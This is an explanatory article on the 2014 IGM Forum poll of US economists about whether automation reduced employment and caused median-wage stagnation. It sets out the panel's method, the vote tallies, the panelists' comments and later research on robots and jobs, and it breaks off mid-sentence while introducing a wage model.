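# The 2014 IGM Forum poll of US economists on robots, employment and wages

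## The panel, its method and the debate of early 2014

The IGM Forum at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polls prominent economists on public policy. On 25 February 2014 it published the votes of its 45-member US panel on two statements about automation. The first was that "advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States"; 34 panelists agreed and one disagreed. The second was that computers and automation were "a central reason" why the US median wage had stayed flat for ten years while productivity rose; 15 agreed, nine disagreed and 13 were uncertain.

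The employment statement is about technological unemployment, meaning work lost to technical change, especially work that does not come back. The wage statement is about the median wage, which half of workers earn more than and half earn less than. Productivity here means output per hour of work. The Initiative on Global Markets, which ran the forum, later became the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, according to Chicago Booth's *Sam Kwei, ’14, on the Importance of Scholarship*. The Clark Center's results page, *Robots*, still lists every vote by name.

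Both statements look back. Most people arguing about robots in early 2014 were looking forward.

### Why the question was live

In January 2014 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of MIT, published *The Second Machine Age*. They argued that computers were starting to do for mental work what the steam engine had done for muscle, and that this would create great wealth but spread it very unevenly. Four months earlier Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations that might become technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. They worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on official descriptions of those jobs, and used it to score 702 occupations. The 47% was the share of jobs in occupations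 that scored above 70%. Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many of those jobs would disappear.

The weak labor market made people more receptive to such claims. Employers had cut close to nine million jobs during and after the recession that began in December 2007, and in February 2014 payroll employment was still below its earlier peak. Unemployment had fallen to 6.7%, partly because people had left the labor market. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, had dropped from about 66% to 63%, in good part because baby boomers were retiring. The median wage, after inflation, had also hardly moved through the 2000s, even though output per hour kept growing. One explanation was job polarization, in which high-wage and low-wage jobs grow in number while middle-wage jobs decline.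 David Autor of MIT, who had done as much as anyone to document it, was on the Chicago panel.

Economists usually analyze automation in general equilibrium, which means following a change through all markets at once. A machine that replaces ten clerks may also lower a price, and customers then spend the savings on something that other people have to make. The employment statement concerns the total after all these effects, whereas a count of exposed occupations covers only the first step. Pew Research Center asked a different group of experts how advances in robotics and AI would affect jobs in the future. Worries among the 1,896 who responded included permanent unemployment and the effects on white-collar work. A panelist could have shared all these worries and still agreed with the employment statement.

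### How the panel works

The panel grew out of a complaint that the media and the political process paint economists "as more divided than they are", as Anil Kashyap, a Booth professor who led the project, told a Reuters columnist in January 2013. His example, in the column as Dawn carried it, was the gold standard, which had found real political support even though 93% of the panel disagreed that it could improve price stability or employment. Chicago Booth dates the panel to 2011. ThinkAdvisor's *Economic Think Tank Polls Experts on Key Policy Questions* (2011) reported that the website opened to the public that November with 40 members. The organizers planned a poll every week, but they ran 24 in 2013, according to Chicago Booth's *Five Issues Economists (Mostly) Agreed On in 2013* (2013).

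The center chooses the panel's members. According to the criteria published with the automation poll (Initiative on Global Markets, 2014), they are senior faculty who work at the most elite US research universities and have a keen interest in public policy. The organizers wanted the panel to cover the major areas of economics and to include people from different regions, older and younger scholars, and Democrats, Republicans and Independents. They also saw it as an advantage if journalists and other economists would recognize the members' names.

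Topics come from the public and, often, from the panelists. Faculty at the center write a statement and usually send a draft to the panel, inviting members to point out problems with the wording. Typically a handful suggest clarifications. The faculty then settle the final text and email it to each member individually. Members answer online when convenient and may consult anything beforehand. The procedure includes no joint discussion.

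This kind of drafting removes only some ambiguities. The meaning of the 2014 wage statement depends on the word "central", which nobody defined. Since September 2022, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the polls have used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", and the center defines both.

Panelists can answer "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "no opinion". The center distinguishes "uncertain", for economists who know the subject but find the evidence on the exact claim ambiguous, from "no opinion", for those who feel too far from the subject to judge. Some members do not answer at all, as was the case for three on both automation statements. Everyone who gives a view also rates their confidence in it from 1 to 10 and may add a short comment.

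The center publishes two charts for each statement. One gives raw shares, the number of panelists who chose an answer divided by all the panelists listed. The other weights the answers by confidence:

*confidence-weighted share of an answer = sum of the confidence scores behind that answer ÷ sum of the confidence scores of everyone who gave a view*

Suppose a panel has three members. Ann agrees with confidence 10, Ben is uncertain with confidence 6, and Carl disagrees with confidence 4. Each answer has a raw share of 33%. The confidence scores add up to 20, so the weighted shares are 50% for agreement (10/20), 30% for uncertainty and 20% for disagreement. If Dora joins and votes "no opinion", the raw share of agreement falls to 25%, but the weighted share stays at 50% because she has no confidence score. The weighted chart therefore gives more weight to confident answers and leaves out panelists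 without a score. On the employment statement, Nancy Stokey of Chicago agreed strongly with confidence 10 and Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed with confidence 1, so her vote counted ten times as much as his in the weighted results.

### The ten new members

Ten of the 45 had joined about three months before the automation poll. The votes that elidourado (2015) copied from the site, in *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015*, include none of the ten on 6 November 2013 and all of them on 20 November. The Clark Center's *10 New Economic Experts join the IGM Panel* names them but has no date. The Center files this announcement under 2013, between a poll on Federal Reserve policy and one on low-skilled immigrants. The web page with the automation poll carried the same notice, with the words "this week", which could easily mislead readers into thinking the ten joined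 at the time of the poll.

Three of the four panelists who gave an opinion on the employment statement but did not agree with it were newcomers. Abhijit Banerjee and Liran Einav were uncertain, and Hilary Hoynes disagreed. The fourth, Christopher Udry, was also uncertain and belonged to the older panel. If the center had run the same poll in October 2013, it might well have recorded no disagreement.

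### How far the panel speaks for economists

The center defends the panel's size on statistical grounds, arguing that a sample of "(say) 40 opinions" is enough if it is representative of the broader population. Even a random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way when opinion is evenly split, and this sample was not random. All 45 members in February 2014 worked at seven universities: seven each at Berkeley, Chicago, MIT, Stanford and Yale, six at Harvard and four at Princeton. The panel included no economists from government, business or less famous universities. It is probably a good guide to the views of top American academic economists, but it is much weaker evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

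Most of the members were not specialists in the subject either. Autor and Joseph Altonji study labor markets, and several others work in related fields, but Duffie's field is finance, Eric Maskin and Larry Samuelson are theorists, and Barry Eichengreen is a historian of international money. Claudia Goldin of Harvard, a leading historian of the American labor market, still voted in July 2013 but had left the panel by November.

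Two papers from 2013 offer some evidence on how much this matters. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) examined the panel's answers to 80 questions up to 30 October 2012, about 2,800 responses, looking for disagreement and for camps. Only 6% of the responses opposed the consensus, and 32 of the 80 questions had no such response. Members whose own field matched the question were about 3 percentage points less likely to be uncertain than the others, but no more or less likely to reject the consensus. This somewhat eases the concern about the theorists and finance professors.

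Gordon and Dahl defined consensus leniently, though. On one question about the Federal Reserve, 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed to some degree, and they counted this as consensus because nobody agreed. When they required people to give the same answer (agree, uncertain or disagree), 30% of responses differed from the most common one. The wage statement stands out even under the lenient definition, because nine of the 42 panelists who responded to it (21%) took the opposite side from the larger group, compared with one in 42 on the employment statement.

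They attributed disagreement to thin evidence. Where the academic literature on a question was large, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than where there was none, and the share rejecting the consensus was 8 points lower. They classified the literatures by size themselves and called this a judgment call. They found no liberal and conservative camps. Colleagues in the same department did not tend to vote together, nor did people with doctorates from the same school, and a search for clusters found only weak evidence of three or four individuals who differed from the rest and from one another.

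Critics doubted that the panel's agreement extended to the profession. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* compared the finding with a survey of economics professors on 17 policy questions, in which the average answers of Democratic and Republican voters often differed widely. The two results are compatible if the panel agreed because its members resemble one another. Collins, in *Consensus in economics and biology*, asked what should count as a high level of consensus. His benchmark was climate science, where surveys put disagreement over the human role in climate change at 6% or less, and he suspected that a wider group of respondents and a broader question would reveal disagreement in biology too. Paul Krugman, who discussed the Gordon and Dahl paper at the economists' annual meeting, accepted that economists share a large body of knowledge but made an exception for booms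 and busts, on which he thought them both divided and biased. That exception has some bearing on the wage statement, which covers a decade that included a financial crisis.

Gordon and Dahl also give a reason to be careful with the charts weighted by confidence, which reflect where panelists went to graduate school as well as what they know. Average confidence was 6.1. Expertise in the topic raised it by 0.7 points and a large literature on the topic by 1.1, as one would want in a weighting scheme. But a doctorate from Chicago raised it by 1.5 points compared with one from Berkeley, and a doctorate from MIT by 1.3, both more than expertise did. Men rated their confidence 0.3 points higher than women did, and having worked in Washington raised it by half a point.

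The second paper, *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), compared the panel with the public. It put 19 of the panel's questions, without the jargon, to representative samples of roughly 1,000 US households between December 2011 and December 2012. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the 41 experts and the public by 35 percentage points on average. The economists leaned further left and trusted markets more than the public did, but the gap was still 30 points when they were compared with Democrats who also trusted markets. It ranged from 5 points on school vouchers to 70 on carbon taxes, and it tended to be widest where the economists agreed most. Telling people what the experts thought did little to bring their views closer to the experts'. Support for a carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, and belief that stock prices are hard to predict fell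 from 55% to 42%.

Sapienza and Zingales suspected that economists and the public were answering different questions. Among the economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, and 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public's figures were nearly the same for both questions, at 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales proposed that economists answer the question as literally worded, knowing their colleagues will see the answers and relying on textbook assumptions, while other people answer the question they think lies behind the words. They warned against using the panel's votes as a policy tool. Zingales was then both a director of the center and a member of the panel.

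None of the 19 questions concerned automation, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been on the statements of 2014. But the employment statement looks likely to divide them in the same way. An economist reads it as a claim about total national employment over a long period, while a reader who has watched a plant replace its welders may take it to mean that machines do not put people out of work, which the panel was never asked.

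## The vote on employment: why most of the panel said automation had not reduced it

Thirty-four panelists agreed with the employment statement, eight of them strongly. Banerjee, Einav and Udry were uncertain. Hoynes disagreed with a confidence score of 9 but left no comment to explain her vote. The shares below are based on the votes and confidence scores that the Clark Center lists.

| Answer | Panelists | Sum of confidence scores | Raw share | Confidence-weighted share |
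|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 8 | 65 | 18% | 25% |
| Agree | 26 | 162 | 58% | 63% |
| Uncertain | 3 | 21 | 7% | 8% |
| Disagree | 1 | 9 | 2% | 4% |
| No opinion | 4 | – | 9% | – |
| Did not answer | 3 | – | 7% | – |

Agreement was 76% in the raw count (34 of 45 people) and 88% when weighted by confidence (227 of 257 points). The weighted figure is higher because it leaves out the seven people who gave no view. Without them, 34 of 38 agreed, or 89%. Weighting then lowers the figure slightly, because the four who did not agree were more confident on average (7.5) than the 34 who did (6.7).

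Of the 28 longer-serving panelists who gave a view, 27 agreed that automation had not reduced employment, compared with seven of the ten newcomers. This difference may be a coincidence. If the four who did not agree had been a random selection from these 38 panelists, three or more of them would have been newcomers about one time in 20.

### The reasons in the comments

Fourteen panelists added a comment. Five of them made some form of the most common argument, that automation destroys jobs but the loss is temporary or does not reduce total employment. David Autor wrote that automation had reduced employment temporarily but not over the long run, and Austan Goolsbee also limited his agreement to the long run. Larry Samuelson mentioned "significant displacement" and costly adjustments. Robert Shimer thought automation had not reduced net employment, though workers had lost their jobs to it.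 Oliver Hart wrote that displaced workers had found jobs elsewhere, "as theory might predict".

*The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Mishel and Bivens, 2017) uses farming to illustrate the theory behind the majority's answer, general equilibrium. Agriculture employed around 50% of US workers in 1880 and 20% in 1940, yet the country still fed itself and employment grew in other industries. Markus Brunnermeier made the same point briefly in his comment, saying that new jobs had opened up, for example in services.

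Hart's claim goes further than the theory supports, though, because new jobs can appear without going to the people who lost the old ones. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, followed age groups through the US census as they grew older and found that employment in occupations exposed to new technology fell among people already in them. The decline was not due only to young people avoiding those occupations. In their simpler estimates, the effect grew steadily with age. These findings fit Samuelson's version, which includes costly adjustments, better than Hart's.

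Steven Kaplan, Nancy Stokey and Caroline Hoxby based their answers on long-run history. Kaplan pointed out that automation and employment had both increased greatly over a hundred years. Hoxby thought it was hard to be certain about a general equilibrium question, but saw little in economic history to suggest that mechanization had reduced employment. Pete Klenow agreed "to a first order approximation", which allows for a small loss.

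William Nordhaus and Kenneth Judd had doubts about using employment as the measure. Nordhaus would have asked about unemployment, because a statement about employment has to allow for income effects. As people grow richer, they tend to work less by retiring earlier or studying longer, so automation could lower employment without forcing anyone out of a job. Judd similarly wrote that employment is irrelevant if people choose to work less.

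The unemployment rate has the opposite fault, since it counts only people who are looking for work. A welder who stops looking for work after a layoff and goes on disability insurance is no longer counted as unemployed. Di Giacomo and Lerch, in *Robots and Non-Participation*, estimated that each additional industrial robot in the United States between 1993 and 2014 pushed four workers out of the labor force. In heavily automated regions these people took early retirement or disability insurance, so the wording that Nordhaus preferred would have left them out.

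The other two comments came from panelists who were uncertain. Udry wrote that the effects were mixed across skill levels. Liu and colleagues' results support him, showing that technology shifted demand toward occupations with more education and higher pay over the twentieth century. But gains for some groups and losses for others can add up to any total, so mixed effects are a reason for uncertainty only if nobody knows how large those gains and losses are. Banerjee's objection was more basic and applies to most of the comments on the other side.

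### Two centuries of compounding

Stokey made the boldest argument. If automation had reduced employment over the last two centuries, she wrote, "almost no one would be working anymore". Her reasoning depends on compounding, and the arithmetic is easy to check:

*share of jobs left = (1 − annual loss)^number of years*

If 1% of jobs were lost each year, 13% would be left after 200 years (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). That is close to what Stokey described and very different from the United States today. With a loss of 0.1% a year, 82% would be left, and with 0.05% a year, 90%.

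A shortfall of 10% built up over 200 years would be very hard to find in the historical figures, because over the same period most Americans left farming, children stopped working, retirement became normal and women moved into paid jobs in large numbers. The record therefore rules out a large, steady effect, but I would not conclude more from it.

 

A small, steady loss remains possible, as does a large one that lasted a decade or two and then stopped. Mishel and Bivens calculated that about 13% of employment moved between occupations in the 1940s, compared with 6% in 2000–2010. David Deming and Lawrence Summers of Harvard also found an unusually stable stretch between 1990 and 2017, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025). By this measure, at least, the panel voted near the end of a stable period.

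### What employment would have been without automation

Banerjee wrote that it was not easy to find evidence either way on whether automation had shifted the aggregate labor demand curve down. This curve shows how many workers employers want at each wage. It can shift down while employment rises if enough new people start looking for work.

Suppose a country has 100 million jobs, and population growth alone would raise that to 150 million. If automation removes five million, statisticians will count 145 million. Employment will have risen by 45 million even though automation reduced it by five million. Nobody observes the counterfactual, the 150 million jobs that would have existed without automation.

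Kaplan's comment that employment had increased does not address this problem. Autor cited somewhat better evidence, the labor force participation rate, which allows for population growth. The rate rose from about 59% in the late 1940s to 67% in 2000. But women's participation nearly doubled over those years while men's fell by more than ten points, so the total depended heavily on a social change with many causes. Technology may have been one of them, since Liu and colleagues found that it consistently raised demand for occupations with a larger share of women.

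The employment statement can be read in two ways. It can mean that employment did not fall as automation advanced, which is clearly true over the long run, or that employment is no lower than it would have been without automation, which the comments support much less. Economists would normally mean the second, since "reduced" is a claim about cause.

The same difficulty affects current estimates. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million projected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. The researchers thought AI might be responsible, mainly through slower hiring, but they also named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate uses the trend line as the counterfactual, so a different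 starting year would give a different number of missing jobs.

### *Robots and Jobs*

One way around the problem is to compare places that automated a lot with places that automated little. Daron Acemoglu, who had agreed with the employment statement at confidence 9, did this with Pascual Restrepo of Boston University in *Robots and Jobs*, which they circulated in 2017 and published in 2020. They studied industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint or assemble without an operator. The United States added about one of these for every thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

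"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" divides the country into 722 commuting zones, which roughly correspond to local labor markets. It estimates each zone's exposure to robots by combining the share of workers in each of 19 industries before robots spread with the growth of robot use in that industry. Zones with many car plants have high exposure because carmakers use 38% of all industrial robots. The paper measures the growth of robot use in European countries that were ahead of the United States, which helps to exclude cases where an American industry might have bought robots because it was in trouble for some other reason.

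One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. This amounted to a loss of about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Employment and wage trends in the exposed zones had not differed from those elsewhere between 1970 and 1990, and the result held without Detroit and after controls for Chinese imports.

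These estimates compare places, so they do not give a national total. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Arizona, and the profits may go to owners living anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add these gains back, assuming, among other things, that robots cut costs by 30% and that one robot does the work of three people. The estimated national losses were about half the local ones: 0.2 percentage points of employment, 0.42% of wages and 3.3 jobs per robot, or 400,000 jobs in total. They advised more caution about these figures than about the local ones.

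Acemoglu's vote conflicts with this result less than it seems to, because he had voted on automation in general, and the study found no negative effect on employment from other information technology or from capital investment as a whole. The national loss is also small. By the study's conversion, 0.39 points is roughly a 1% fall in employment, so 0.2 points is about half of one percent. Over 14 years, that is about 0.04% a year. Two centuries at that rate would still leave 92% of jobs, so Stokey's test could not detect a loss this small.

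When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger. They suggested that wages had kept adjusting and that some of the early job losses had been reversed. If so, displacement was partly temporary, but part of the recovery in employment came with lower pay.

### The objection to the national figure

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, replied to the 2017 version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper. It estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced employment by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, equivalent to 360,000 to 670,000 jobs.

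Mishel and Bivens accepted the local estimates as high-quality work but objected to the step from local to national estimates, which relies on a model's assumptions. The model assumes full employment at the start and end of the period, which leaves no role for changes in total spending. It also assumes competitive labor markets, in which supply and demand alone set wages. If robots displaced workers mostly from unionized industries, wages might fall because unions had lost bargaining power, and the model's explanation would be wrong. Mishel and Bivens also noted that unemployment had risen in the zones with many robots, which should not happen in a labor market that always clears.

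This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it does not show that the true loss is smaller. Mishel and Bivens acknowledged that a more realistic model could give a larger loss. Robots may move income from workers to owners, who save more of it, and the resulting drop in spending could eliminate more jobs.

Their argument about scale is harder to answer. Even 670,000 jobs over 17 years is only about 40,000 a year, roughly 2% of net job gains at the time. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, nearly 12 times the effect of robots. Robot use grew just as fast in the 1990s, when that share was rising.

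They went too far in arguing that other technology probably creates many more jobs than robots displace, on the grounds that investment in it is so much larger. In the 2020 version, the estimated effect of information technology on local employment is positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it supports little more than the claim that there was no visible harm.

### Estimates since then

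Later studies of robots disagree even about the direction of the effect, so no single study deserves much weight. John Chung and Yong Suk Lee studied 2005 to 2016 and found that early losses of jobs and wages reversed as firms and workers adjusted. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023) takes its title from their estimate. Lerch (2025) found in *From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs* that robots lowered employment between 1993 and 2014 by 3.7 percentage points among men and 1.6 among women, both many times Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate.

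Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal overall relationship between robots and employment, but adverse effects in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. The US result matters more here than the average because the employment statement is about the United States. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney also link robots to lower US employment. In a passage from their review of the fall in the US employment rate, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, they name trade and robots as the most important causes of the decline within age groups.

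Robots are only a small part of automation, and Liu and colleagues tried to cover much more of it. They used patents to track new technology from the mid-nineteenth century onward, and a language model to describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They measured how closely the text of the patents matched the tasks. Occupations whose tasks matched more closely on average later lost employment relative to others. The loss was smaller where the close matches were concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift to their other tasks. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did, whereas software that files an economist's expenses frees up time for economics. Employment also grew across all occupations in industries with a larger number of relevant patents.

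This is probably the best long-run evidence for the mechanism that Hart and Brunnermeier had in mind, but it consists of comparisons between occupations and between industries. If technology had removed 5% of all jobs evenly, these comparisons would not show it. Banerjee's difficulty therefore remains for the national total, and newer data have not resolved it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly reflects evidence up to June 2026, found some effect of AI on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but a small, mixed and hard-to-discern effect on the labor market as a whole.

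## The vote on wages: why the panel split, and whether the two answers fit together

The panel was far more divided on wages than on jobs. Fifteen panelists agreed with the wage statement, none strongly. Thirteen were uncertain, eight disagreed, and Angus Deaton of Princeton disagreed strongly. The shares below again come from the votes and confidence scores on the Clark Center page.

| Answer | Panelists | Sum of confidence scores | Raw share | Share of those with a view | Confidence-weighted share |
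|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree | 15 | 85 | 33% | 41% | 43% |
| Uncertain | 13 | 59 | 29% | 35% | 30% |
| Disagree | 8 | 48 | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 8 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| No opinion | 5 | – | 11% | – | – |
| Did not answer | 3 | – | 7% | – | – |

Agreement was therefore 33% or 43%, depending on the chart, and neither is a majority. Most of the gap comes from leaving out the eight people who gave no view, which raises the share to 41% (15 of 37). Weighting by confidence adds only two more points to agreement, while it raises disagreement from 24% to 28%. It shrinks the uncertain share because the uncertain had an average confidence of 4.5, compared with 5.7 among those who agreed and 6.2 among those who disagreed. David Autor later quoted the weighted figure of 43%.

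The panelists also trusted their answers less. Average confidence was 5.4, against 6.8 on the employment statement.

None of the seven Berkeley economists agreed with the statement on wages. Five were uncertain, and Hilary Hoynes and Emmanuel Saez disagreed. Chance alone would produce such a result for Berkeley about one time in 60, but the panel draws on several universities, so the chance of a gap like this at any one or more of them is higher.

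### What the panelists blamed instead

Fourteen panelists commented, and 11 of them mentioned causes other than information technology and automation.

| Other cause | Agreed with the wage statement | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or globalization | Autor, Shimer | – | Banerjee, Brunnermeier |
| Financial crisis | – | Greenstone, Kaplan | – |
| Government policy | – | Eichengreen, Kaplan | – |
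| Stagnant education levels | – | Greenstone | – |
| Health care costs | – | – | Currie |
| Weaker unions | Autor | – | – |
| Winner-take-all markets beyond IT | – | – | Brunnermeier |
| Others, not named | Hart | Hoxby | Nordhaus |

Trade was the alternative explanation panelists named most often, and those who named it split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. Autor agreed, though he thought technology and trade were probably the two largest factors. Abhijit Banerjee disagreed, writing that there were "so many other factors including trade". They may have differed over how much technology mattered, or they may have shared the same view of the economy but read the word "central" differently. If technology and trade each explained 30% of the stagnation, a panelist who took "central" to mean "among the largest" would agree, while one who took it to mean "larger than any other" would not.

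Oliver Hart agreed with the wage statement, though he wrote only that the loss of unskilled jobs "may well be a factor". Barry Eichengreen made a firmer claim, calling information technology and automation "A reason, among others", but voted "uncertain". Both gave a confidence score of 6. Ray Fair of Yale, who had agreed with the employment statement, voted "no opinion" and commented, "Question is too broad."

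Eichengreen added that other policies could have offset technology's effect. A tax cut for workers or a higher minimum wage might hide some of the damage that machines do to pay, in which case the flat median would understate the role of technology. Caroline Hoxby and Michael Greenstone doubted that anyone could separate the causes soon. Hoxby thought technology that favors skilled workers was probably one cause of many, but that general equilibrium problems like this "cannot be sorted definitively". She seems to have been quite sure of this, since her confidence of 8 was the highest among those who voted uncertain.

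None of the comments claimed that technology had played no part. But Deaton and four of the eight who disagreed left no comment, and some of them may have thought it had played none.

### The facts behind the statement

The wage statement presupposes that the median wage had stagnated and productivity had risen. A panelist who doubted either had no good way to vote.

The evidence for stagnation was fairly strong. In 2013 the Economic Policy Institute reported ten years of flat wages in all job categories and most demographic groups. Wages were flat even for workers with college degrees, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which computers raise the pay of educated people and hold down everyone else's.

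Some people still dispute the premise. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment*, a 2018 blog post that discussed the poll, one reader cited a Minneapolis Fed calculation. It showed that median income rose by 44% to 62% for most types of household between 1976 and 2006, after corrections for inflation, household size and missing kinds of income. But these figures cover a different period, and household income can grow without any rise in hourly pay if a second person takes a job or benefits increase.

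Another reader argued that health insurance had taken the place of raises. Janet Currie similarly thought rising health costs might matter more than technology for the median worker. *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) provides a rough check. Benefits have grown faster than wages and salaries since the 1980s, but total compensation has grown only about 3% more than wages and salaries alone. That is too little to explain the stagnation on average. Health insurance could still matter more for middle earners, because a family plan costs about the same for a clerk as for a manager and so takes up a larger share of the clerk's compensation.

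Productivity, measured as output per hour, grew 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, down from 2.8% in the preceding decade, according to Brookings Institution figures quoted by Slate Star Codex. A median wage that kept pace would have risen about 14% over the ten years, which is roughly the shortfall the panel had to explain. The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the idea that automation had sped up.

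The median wage has grown since, by 0.9% a year after inflation from 2019 to 2024 and by 0.8% in 2025, when it reached $25.67 an hour, according to EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. Kenneth Judd had agreed with the wage statement but saw "no reason to believe" that the effect was permanent. The later figures are consistent with his view, but they do not show why wages started to grow again.

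### Scott Alexander's question

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, could not reconcile the two results. He took the panel to believe that automation had not reduced employment in the past but was making wages stagnate now. He thought automation could not depress wages without reducing employment, because of the minimum wage. If machines make a person's work worth less and the law stops employers from paying less, employers should hire fewer people.

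He overstated the second result, since only 15 of 45 panelists had agreed with it. But his question applies to almost all of those 15, because 14 of them had also agreed that automation had not reduced employment. The exception, Christopher Udry, was uncertain about employment. Hoynes was the only panelist who disagreed with the employment statement, yet she did not consider automation a central reason for flat wages.

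The two answers can fit together partly because the statements cover different periods. "Historically" meant two centuries to Nancy Stokey and one to Steven Kaplan, whereas the wage statement covers "the past decade". Someone who believes that displaced workers need 10 or 20 years to recover can agree with both. Alexander considered this possibility after reading Judd's comment, wondering whether the country was just in a temporary bad period.

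Both statements can also be true of a single decade. Imagine a town with 11 workers, where new software takes over three of the five jobs that pay $20 an hour. The three people who held those jobs find work at $12. The software makes the three best-paid workers more productive, so their pay rises from $40 to $50.

| | Workers at $12 | Workers at $20 | Best-paid workers | Mean wage | Median wage |
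|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 5 | 3 at $40 | $23.27 | $20 |
| After | 6 | 2 | 3 at $50 | $23.82 | $12 |

All 11 people still have jobs, and the mean wage has gone up by 2%. But the median wage, which is the sixth highest, has fallen from $20 to $12.

A minimum wage below $12 changes nothing here, because nobody in the town earns less than $12. It limits how far pay can fall, but still allows a fall from $20 to $12. In 2014 the federal minimum was $7.25 and the median US wage was about $17, so workers in the middle could lose much of their pay before reaching the minimum. Alexander's reasoning does apply to workers who earn close to the minimum. If the only other work available to the three displaced workers were worth $6 an hour to an employer, the minimum wage would keep them out of a job.

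Alexander came close to this answer later in the same post. He concluded, with 70% confidence, that robots were taking middle-skill jobs and pushing many people into worse ones, which he called "technological underemployment". In a follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*, he still wished he had a better answer on wage stagnation and asked readers for more literature.

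Average wages can rise with automation in a full model of the economy too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fall in labor's share of US income from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower this share further but raise average wages, possibly with greater inequality and lower wages in some sectors. The proof assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling capital and labor doubles output.

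The example shows that the two votes are compatible, but not that the US economy worked this way. The effect on the median wage depends largely on where displaced workers go. If the three displaced workers in the town had moved up into $40 jobs, the median would have doubled to $40.

### Did workers move into worse jobs?

Three months before the poll, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) examined this question in *Don't Blame the Robots* and found little support for the story of displacement from the middle. They challenged the theory that computers take over routine tasks, causing job polarization, which then changes the pattern of wages. Autor, who had helped develop this theory, gave them his data and programs.

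Their main objection concerns timing. Middle-wage occupations have been shrinking as a share of employment since the 1950s, mostly because high-wage occupations grew from 20.9% of employment in 1959 to 25.2% in 1979 and 34.0% in 2007. Yet *Don't Blame the Robots*, a summary from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, points out that wages grew quickly at all levels in the first decades of this period. Wage growth became slow and unequal only around 1980. The shift in occupations stayed much the same throughout, so it is a poor explanation for the change in wage growth.

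This argument is good but not decisive, because steady pressure on middle-wage jobs could do more harm once unions had weakened and the minimum wage had lost value. Eichengreen's remark about offsetting policies allows for this possibility.

The figures for the 2000s are a harder objection to answer. According to *Don't Blame the Robots*, low-wage occupations gained ground on the middle and the top in that decade, as the example requires, but their share of employment rose only from 19.7% in 1999 to 20.0% in 2007. In the 11-worker town, the low-wage share rises from 27% to 55%. A shift of 0.3 percentage points could hardly move the median wage, although the figures stop before the recession, when the shift may have been larger.

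Mishel and colleagues also looked at wages and employment together. If computers had raised demand for waiters, cleaners and care workers, both their numbers and their pay should have risen. But nearly all of their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and most of the growth in their share came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. This counts against a rise in demand, but it is what one would expect if displaced workers were crowding into these jobs, so on this point the evidence fits Alexander's underemployment fairly well. The shift was again small, as service occupations' share of employment rose only 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007.

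The three economists' broadest finding is that an occupation's growth or decline was only weakly related to changes in its pay. A large and growing part of the rise in inequality occurred among people in the same detailed occupation. They did not rule out technology as the cause, but argued that existing theories failed to show how it had this effect.

### Measuring lost tasks instead of lost jobs

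Daron Acemoglu, who agreed with the wage statement at confidence 9, the highest of anyone, later used a different method with Pascual Restrepo. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), they followed 500 groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex, from 1980 to 2016. They estimated how much automation had reduced labor's share of income in each industry, and assigned that loss to the groups that had done routine work there. A group's total loss is its task displacement, roughly the share of its former work that machines had taken over.

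In simplified form, their model links this measure to pay as follows:

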